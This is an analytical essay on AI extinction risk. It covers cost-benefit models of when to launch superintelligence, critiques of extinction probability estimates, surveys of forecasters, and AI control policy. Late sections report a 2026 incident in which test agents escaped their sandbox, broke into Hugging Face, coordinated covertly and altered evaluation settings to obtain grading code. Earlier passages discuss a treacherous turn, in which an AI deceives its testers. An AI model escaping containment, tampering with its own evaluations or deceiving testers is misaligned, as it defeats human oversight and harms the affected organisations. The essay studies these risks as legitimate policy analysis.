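In another version of the model, developers can test the system. They initially consider risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely, so the average is 50%. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time. If developers ran one test at the start, a pass would lower the average to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails, rather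 than to set a launch date in advance.

Using tests to identify dangerous systems assumes that these systems fail more often than safe ones. A system capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn would pass every time. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) makes the same objection to the tests that AI companies now use. Those tests work only if the system is unable or unwilling to deceive the testers, which is part of what the testers need to find out.

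The best launch date also differs between people. In the main example, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to wait only about four months, while someone who expects to live another 60 should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. A government that prioritizes the worst-off should therefore generally prefer an earlier date.

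### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper reckless. He is shocked that it never mentions consent, and thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. In his 2025 paper, he calls for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. The Future of Life Institute's statement, quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), also makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting its proposed ban.

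Bostrom has answered similar criticism by pointing out that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, and that working out the trade-offs can help the patient decide. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation. But a heart patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life, while a launch would risk everyone's, including those of young people who wanted to wait. Bostrom also notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 90% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would therefore pass his first test, since the average is 140 years. Most people would consider that mass murder. Yet a long pause would also lead to the deaths of people who had not consented to it, so requiring consent does not automatically favour delay.

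A second objection concerns what people want. Häggström predicts that the average person would not accept a 20% or even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000, and that most people would find the question absurd. He cites no survey, but he is right that Bostrom's models count the length and quality of people's lives and leave out most of their other wishes. People may want their country or culture to survive them. Bostrom replies that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk. He also argues that the effects of concern for family roughly cancel out, because it gives old people with grandchildren a reason to wait and young people with grandparents a reason to hurry.

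This objection is weaker against cost-benefit analysis in general. The value of a statistical life comes from people's own choices, and Shulman and Thornley would add whatever people are willing to pay for moral reasons. If citizens would pay a great deal to prevent human extinction as such, the calculation can include that amount.

Häggström's last complaint is that the paper ignores future people, whom he and many others care about. Bostrom states that he is examining only one point of view, which Häggström regards as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom promote haste and then disown it. Bostrom has said that he does not consider the person-affecting view a complete account of what matters, but treats it as one part of a more plausible view. He accepts that people may quote the paper carelessly. The paper says that its analysis does not imply any particular policy. Giving future people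 even some weight would lengthen the delay.

Häggström's earlier position was closer to Russell's. In 2025, he called longtermism an "impractical detour", because AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030. He also discussed a statement by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI. If developers accepted a risk that high for each new model, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 releases. Bostrom's basic models don't include this cumulative risk because they assume a single launch, after which the danger from AI is over.

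### Paying for safety with money or with time

Jones seems to want enormous efforts to reduce a 1% risk, while Bostrom would accept a risk of 19%. Jones is asking how much money to spend on safety, where the most a country can lose is some of its income, while Bostrom is asking how long to delay AI, where each year of delay means more deaths. Someone could agree with both and conclude that governments should spend heavily on safety but delay only while the risk is falling fast.

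Jones has reached both kinds of conclusion. In a 2024 paper he asked what extinction risk would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises his result as showing that growth justifies the risk only if people keep getting substantial value from extra income as they become richer, or if AI also greatly extends their lives. Jones calls it surprising that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

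In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50% and more funding raises safety progress from 10% to 50% a year, the wait before launch falls from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 3.4%. More people would live until the launch, and a larger share of them would survive it.

The next table uses his death rates to compare three policies for a system with a 20% risk today. It assumes that the ten-year pause cuts the risk by 10% a year and that a large safety programme could halve it in one year.

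| Policy | Extinction risk at launch | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 20% | 1,120 years |
| Large safety programme, launch in one year | 10% | 1,230 years |
| Ten-year pause | 7% | 1,023 years |

A government that ranked policies first by extinction risk would choose the pause, while one that wanted the longest lives for people now alive would choose the safety programme. At $10 million a life, the programme's ten-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk is worth $1 million a person, so it would be worth funding even at a very high price. The pause ranks last for people now alive because of the deaths during its ten years. If only 1% of people died each year, the pause would rank above launching now but still below the programme.

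Other costs of waiting depend on who waits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single AI lab and includes the danger from the systems it already has. In this model, a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes more future danger than those systems create during that month. According to the paper, a lab that waits will also have more computing power when it resumes, so it may not follow the same path as before.

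The difference between money and time also limits Shulman and Thornley's claim that cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy. The claim is plausible for spending, where the best measures pass both tests, but much less plausible for timing. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model is when the risk has fallen to 19%. At the same rate, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which counts only extinction, gives a launch risk of about 1%. Shulman and Thornley themselves list very cautious regulation of new technology among the burdens a longtermist policy would impose, because it could cause people now alive to miss out on cures for their diseases.

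## The case against relying on extinction estimates

Each cost-benefit calculation starts from someone's judgement about probability, such as Jones's 1% or the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk that Shulman and Thornley expect from their programme. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on such numbers. They say that a government needs good grounds for an estimate before it restricts what people may do, and that nobody has such grounds for any particular probability of extinction from AI. They do not object to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts privately, and they largely accept that a unique event can have a probability.

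### Three grounds for an estimate

A forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past frequencies, deducing it from a model, or asking the sceptic to trust an expert's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction risk from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of a group of similar drivers, called a *reference class*. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only 20%. For extinction from AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

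Even plentiful data may not make an extinction estimate reliable. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the death tolls followed a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a three in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. But the pattern held over three orders of magnitude, and the estimate assumes that it holds over seven more. If the probability of an attack falls slightly faster than the pattern predicts at higher death tolls, the chance of extinction could be 1,000 times smaller.

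Researchers can use a model to deduce the extinction risk from asteroids, but no accepted theory lets them do this for AI. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

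Forecasters often break the route to extinction into steps and multiply the probabilities of each, which can mislead when the steps are connected. Titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low. A candidate who survives the early stages probably has strengths that also help in the later ones.

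Estimates of extinction risk from AI have to rely on expert judgement, and experts' figures differ by factors of 100 or more. The public's estimates also vary widely, depending on how the question is asked. According to titotal, one group's median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2% when researchers asked for a percentage, and one in 30 million when they gave examples of rare events and asked for odds.

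### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' past accuracy may not justify a government's trust in their extinction estimates, because skill at predicting elections need not carry over to AI and the usual scoring rules barely penalise people who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They call this kind of error "empirically undetectable". Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, they calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of the first forecaster coming out ahead.

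That claim is too strong. In their example, the two forecasters answer different questions, about events of every probability, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 questions would be enough to reveal the difference. Larger disagreements would take fewer questions to detect. Suppose one person gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, another gives each of them one in a million, and none of them happens. If the first person were right, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But it is hard to find 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, so this argument depends on the missing reference class.

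Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The rules for scoring forecasts may also push estimates up. A forecaster who finds 1% and one in a million equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. A government that chooses policies by expected value needs exactly this average, even though it looks like an exaggeration.

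They concede that there are reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they do not examine them. They justify this by saying that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof.

### Reasons that citizens can assess

Narayanan and Kapoor base this burden on the view that a liberal democracy cannot legitimately take away people's freedom because of a disputed belief that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on *open-weight models*, AI models that anyone can download and run. Suppose a small company depends on such a model and asks why it must stop using the model. If an official can only say that experts put extinction risk at 3%, the company has nothing to check. On this view, the restriction would be illegitimate even if the 3% estimate were correct.

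Russell also appeals to consent, but he starts with the people a developer endangers, so he asks developers to prove that their systems are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor start with the people a government restricts and ask regulators to justify their fears. When nobody can prove either claim, the policy depends on who has the burden of proof.

The legitimacy argument is strong when an official cites only a percentage, but officials can offer other reasons. Citizens can examine a report that an AI agent escaped its test environment, or an explanation of why the developer's safeguards would fail again. They can also reasonably reject the belief that the risk is negligible. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that many well-informed people take the prospect of imminent superintelligence seriously, and thinks dismissing them as charlatans would be a mistake.

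The argument also applies more to some policies than to others. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast licensing with paying for defences, which leaves people free to build what they like. Most of Shulman and Thornley's programme is spending of this kind, so it needs less justification than a halt, although taxpayers still have to fund it.

### Policies that do not need the number

Narayanan and Kapoor propose an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, because organisations take time to adopt new technology, and they expect people to stay in control of it. They do not use "normal" to mean trivial, and in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan compares AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution.

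They class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against people's intentions with disastrous results, as a *speculative* risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before later measurements ruled out an impact. A speculative risk can still deserve a response, since it would have been foolish to stop tracking YR4 while the estimate was 2%. But astronomers could expect an answer years before any impact, whereas with Bostrom's treacherous turn, the first conclusive evidence might be the takeover itself.

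Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the main difficulty for governments is that protecting against one danger can worsen another. For example, allowing only a few closely watched companies to build advanced AI gives officials a better chance of containing a runaway system. But those companies gain power, and a flaw in one widely used model affects everyone who relies on it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work. They want policies that people with very different values can accept, and that do little harm if their assumptions are wrong. Their central aim is *resilience*, a society's ability to take a shock and keep working.

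The table shows how this approach treats several policies. The second column draws on the 2025 paper and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan.

| Policy | Their position | Likely effect if superintelligence is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Research on risks, transparency rules, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In favour | Helpful |
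| Screening orders for synthetic DNA, fixing software flaws in hospitals and power grids | In favour | Closes some routes to disaster |
| Voluntary tests before release | Acceptable if done well | Helpful unless the system deceives its testers |
| Export controls on advanced chips | A modest step that gains a few months at most | Gains some time |
| Open-weight releases, several competing regulators | Cautiously in favour | May make control harder |
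| Compulsory licences, bans on open-weight models | Against | Possibly necessary |

The policies in the fifth row do not fit well with the accompanying advice that governments pursue them for now and be ready to change course. A government can merge its regulators again, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded if it turns out to be dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose licensing partly for practical reasons: many organisations already know how to build capable models, criminals would ignore the rules, and falling costs would force governments to watch more and more people. They also say that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that made nuclear weapons controllable. Russell would point to advanced chips as a bottleneck, but Kapoor and Narayanan answer that adversaries can match the leading models within months, so restrictions gain little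 time.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay replies to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, Thompson thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action. They reply that an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a better justification, if it acts on undemonstrated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The precedent is a good warning about overreach, but a mistake about encryption could not have caused human extinction.

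They admit that resilience is hard to put into practice because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. The American federal government has a poor record of delivering these. Even if resilience is the better plan, a licensing rule that one agency can enforce might achieve more if nobody carries that plan out.

Some people who reject the premise that AI is normal technology still favor the policies based on it. A critic writing in *AI is not normal technology* thinks those policies may be right because AI is abnormal. In the critic's view, it would be dangerous to slow down defensive uses of AI while adversaries speed up their attacks.

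### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The 2025 paper relied on organisations giving an AI system important decisions only after it had performed well on lesser tasks. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had told it to fetch some quickly would never be given such decisions. In the Hugging Face break-in, however, agents trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them did harm during that evaluation, the stage at which developers should have caught the problem.

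In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation. They also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. In 2025 they were less supportive of liability, partly because it might discourage development. They also want standards for how these companies govern themselves, and more investment in *AI control*, security methods for restraining agents that may misbehave.

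Kapoor and Narayanan still do not rank policies by extinction risk. They think AI safety researchers treat any rogue agent as catastrophic because those researchers assume an endless list of things it might do. Kapoor and Narayanan would instead identify particular dangers and defend against each, starting with cyberattacks. They also think the incidents support their *continuity hypothesis*, since the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. This is some evidence that warnings come before disasters. But people discover only the incidents that agents fail to hide, so the known cases would look clumsy even if other agents had been more careful.

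Narayanan also said in July 2026 that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit that will look for early signs of such a break. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly because they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. If the break comes, their reason for spreading AI widely largely disappears, but models already released will still be in circulation.

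### A defence of forecasts

A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, answered the 2024 essay by arguing that numbers make disagreements clear. People interpret phrases such as "very unlikely" differently. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves find it hard to avoid numbers. When Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, put the risk at 15% and called this optimistic, they wrote that an optimist's figure should be about 1,000 times lower, or 0.015%. Their prediction that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk is also a judgement about probability.

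Numbers also hold people to what they said. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happens, the sceptic's estimate can rise to at most one in 10,000, because anything higher would contradict the first two figures:

0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0001

A worried person who gave extinction a 10% chance and the attack an 80% chance could raise their estimate of extinction to at most 12.5% after the attack. The attack would surprise the sceptic much more, and everyone could see that the worried person had predicted it better.

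The Metaculus forecast for a Russian invasion of Ukraine is good evidence that geopolitical forecasts can be useful, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept, but it is weaker evidence about extinction forecasts, because forecasters never get to learn from the outcome. The forecast stood at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February.

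The two sides disagree less about forecasting events that might come before a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects if the questions are precise. On Metaculus, forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. A government could use better-defined forecasts to decide when to tighten its rules, without settling on a probability of extinction.

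### Resilience when there is no recovery

Resilience usually means recovering from harm, which is impossible after extinction. Backup power stations and a free press would do little good if people had permanently lost the ability to overrule AI systems. Ranking policies by resilience could therefore favour those that deal with frequent, survivable disasters over those that prevent an irreversible one.

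*AI as Normal Technology* offers a partial answer because its concept of resilience includes making harm less likely when a shock occurs, as well as limiting the damage. For example, DNA screening could prevent an engineered pandemic whether a terrorist or an AI system ordered the DNA.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose defending against each danger in turn, but how much this helps depends on the attacker. Suppose there are five ways to cause a global catastrophe and defenders block four. A terrorist group that knows only one way will probably fail, but a superintelligence that can find all five will use the one that remains. The approach therefore suits terrorist groups and AI systems with a limited range of skills. Against a system of the kind Bostrom describes, it might only delay defeat. Prevention would have to come earlier, from control methods and limits on what developers build, and Narayanan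 and Kapoor support control methods much more readily than limits on development.

### Doing nothing is also a bet

The first commenter on the 2024 essay asks whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions, since if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The commenter agrees that policies should be helpful on balance if the risk is negligible, but adds that they should also be helpful if it is high. *Radical Optionality* likewise warns that uncertainty tempts governments to delay, which has its own risks.

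Suppose a licensing law would cost Americans $50 billion and remove a tenth of whatever extinction risk there is. At $10 million a life, 330 million American lives are worth $3,300 trillion.

| Extinction risk without the law | Value of the reduction | Net result of the law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $33 billion | −$17 billion |
| 1% | $3.3 trillion | +$3.25 trillion |

A government that required a benefit at both risk levels would reject the law. Rejecting it saves $17 billion if the risk is 0.01%, but costs almost 200 times as much if the risk is 1%. The example assumes that licensing lowers the risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute, and it leaves out any loss of freedom. But it shows that rejecting every policy that fails at the low end of the range means betting that the risk is low.

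Objections to extinction estimates are strongest when a ranking needs an exact figure. Bostrom's model, for example, can't set a launch date if the starting risk might be anywhere between 0.01% and 50%. But these objections don't justify leaving the risk out of the ranking, which has the same effect as setting it to zero, and nobody has grounds for zero either. Even the case for keeping options open needs a rough judgement. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, bases that case partly on a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years.

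A government can often use a threshold instead of a precise estimate. The licensing law in the example has benefits that exceed its costs if extinction risk is above about one in 6,600. Officials would have to give the company that loses its open-weight model reasons to think that the risk is above that threshold and that licensing would reduce it, but they would not have to defend an estimate of 1% or 3%.

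## How likely extinction is and how good the estimates are

Most groups of researchers and forecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century well above one in 6,600. But median estimates for extinction, or something comparably bad, range from about 0.1% in one group to 20% in another. Part of that gap is real disagreement, and the rest is because the groups were asked about different outcomes over different periods.

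### The newest forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, not the chance of extinction. It described two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

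| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median expert's figures. Extinction would also meet the definition, so the same expert's figure for extinction alone should be lower. In the rapid world, the median expert attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow world.

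An overall figure depends on how likely each world is. In an earlier round, experts gave the rapid world 23%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, and the slow world 28%, according to *A major flaw* (2025). That leaves 49% for a world in between. If the risk in that middle world is between 2% and 10%, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. This estimate is rough, because medians don't combine exactly and *A major flaw* criticises how the Forecasting Research Institute presented the scenario figures. The figures may also be out of date, since experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

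Another recent survey gave much higher estimates for a vaguer outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% from AI with dangerous capabilities and 12.8% from false information, according to a chart in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). LEAP's median estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 was at most 1%. The two results are compatible because false information could do catastrophic harm to a society without killing a tenth of humanity.

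### Older forecasts of extinction

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts, including on extinction, and tried to persuade each other. According to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI experts' median was 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3% for extinction. The superforecasters gave about 2.1% and 0.38%.

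The experts' extinction estimate was therefore about a quarter of their catastrophe estimate, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth. If those ratios still hold, LEAP's 4–8% for catastrophe implies an extinction risk of roughly 0.7% to 2% by 2100. This is only a rough estimate, because the ratios come from people other than LEAP's forecasters, who answered before the release of ChatGPT.

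The largest survey of AI researchers, from October 2023, also predates the recent advances. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The median was 5% for three versions of the question and 10% for the fourth, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Only one version had a time limit, of 100years. Some versions covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so a researcher could have answered 5% to one of these while giving extinction itself almost no chance.

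### What individuals have said

Scribner collected estimates from well-known people in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic published his.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" | Not stated |
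| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |

Scribner points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The choice of definition can change an estimate a lot. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 35%, and the chance that a takeover ends in extinction at 25%, should put the chance of extinction from a takeover at about 9%. That person could honestly give either 35% or 9% as the chance of doom.

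Hubinger's estimate is the only one in the table with both a definite outcome and a deadline, but it has still been misreported. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes him as saying "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", then describes the figure as the chance of destruction by 2030. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

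Prominent sceptics seldom give percentages. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, agrees that any number is a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value human existence. That does not follow under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Franzen's second argument, that people would have comparably powerful AI systems on their side, is stronger, though it requires those systems to be reliable.

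Paul Christiano, who in 2014 doubted that one AI team could easily outgrow the rest of the world, now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). His warning is about loss of control, which people might survive.

### Wording and self-selection

The fourth version of the AI Impacts question, which had the 10% median, covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. The versions with a 5% median covered any cause. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the mention of losing control probably made disaster easier to imagine. Different respondents answered the different versions, so they had no chance to notice the inconsistency.

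*A major flaw* reports a much larger effect than doubling. When researchers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, the median estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000. The respondents were college graduates, and AI researchers may have firmer views, but nobody should treat a percentage from a member of the public as a measurement.

Titotal suggests that estimates may also be too high because people who know they understand AI poorly avoid low probabilities, which would sound overconfident. In Titotal's example, a friend who knows little about volcanoes gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years for this reason, while the scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. The analogy is limited because geologists can study past eruptions, but there are no past superintelligences to study, so no better estimate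 is available to correct a guess about AI.

Surveys about worry don't measure probability either. Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers which one thing about AI most worried them, and 3% named existential risk (Intelligibberish, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, 2026). Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In another poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, but that doesn't mean 73% expect to die (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). More than half of the AI researchers in a third survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026), but someone could favour that whether they put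 the risk at 1% or 50%.

Who answers matters as much as how the question is worded. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about self-selection applies strongly to such a group. The 59 answers also aren't independent, because people at the summit read each other's work and, as titotal notes, a respected thinker's estimate tends to become everyone's starting point. AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group but reports that only 15% of the researchers it contacted replied. Worried researchers may have been more eager to answer, or they may have been too busy, so we can't tell from the response rate alone which way the results are biased.

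### How the forecasters have done so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The AI experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

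LEAP's experts may be repeating the mistake. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved at the time. The forecast is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year for 15 years. About a year later, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, which he had found with the company's AI. This early success fits the earlier pattern, though one case doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

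Across all 38 questions, which included energy and weapons as well as AI, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that assumed every trend would continue. The institute also found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of existential risk. This was a weak test, because there were few questions and only some were about AI. It doesn't show that the people most worried about extinction were right, and it leaves open which group is better at judging extinction risk.

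The errors about AI progress matter more indirectly. LEAP's experts think catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely in the rapid-progress scenario as in the slow one. Anyone who shares that view and has repeatedly expected too little progress should move their estimate towards the higher figure, even if they haven't changed their mind about how machines would behave.

### Why sceptics and worried experts disagree

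The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. Over eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, they considered whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, defined here as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not the reason for these changes.

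Each group could summarise the other's case well, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding. Both also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought that AI goals that lead to extinction would be rarer, that killing every last person would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and that society would respond better to the danger. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

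These differences came from two starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, such as those of Bostrom and Russell, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One commenter on the study argued that if a long argument fails to persuade a group of good forecasters, it is probably not good enough. That is a fair reason to distrust the 20% figure, but the same standard would have counted against anyone who predicted the Olympiad result by reasoning about how AI systems improve.

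Researchers looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of a typical 22.7-point gap between the worried group and the sceptics. The worried group mostly wanted to know about progress in making AI systems pursue the right goals, while the sceptics mostly wanted to know about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power, so evidence that moves one group may not move the other.

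The study's selection of participants was also biased. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the worried participants. The two groups were chosen because they disagreed, so their estimates of 0.12% and 20% don't show how common either view is.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The sceptics got a demonstration in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

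On 19 July, five of the agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *AI #195*.

The table sets the incident beside the steps by which people might lose control and die out.

| Step | What the incident shows |
|---|---|
| AI systems can get past limits that people set | Supported: the agents left their test environment and entered another company's systems |
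| They pursue useful means that nobody asked for | Supported: they went after information about scoring |
| They interfere with the way people check them | Partly supported: five changed evaluation settings |
| They behave well until they are strong enough to win | Untested |
| They gain a lead that nobody can overcome | Untested |
| People cannot regain control | Not in this case: OpenAI paused some of its development |
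| Loss of control ends in extinction | Untested |

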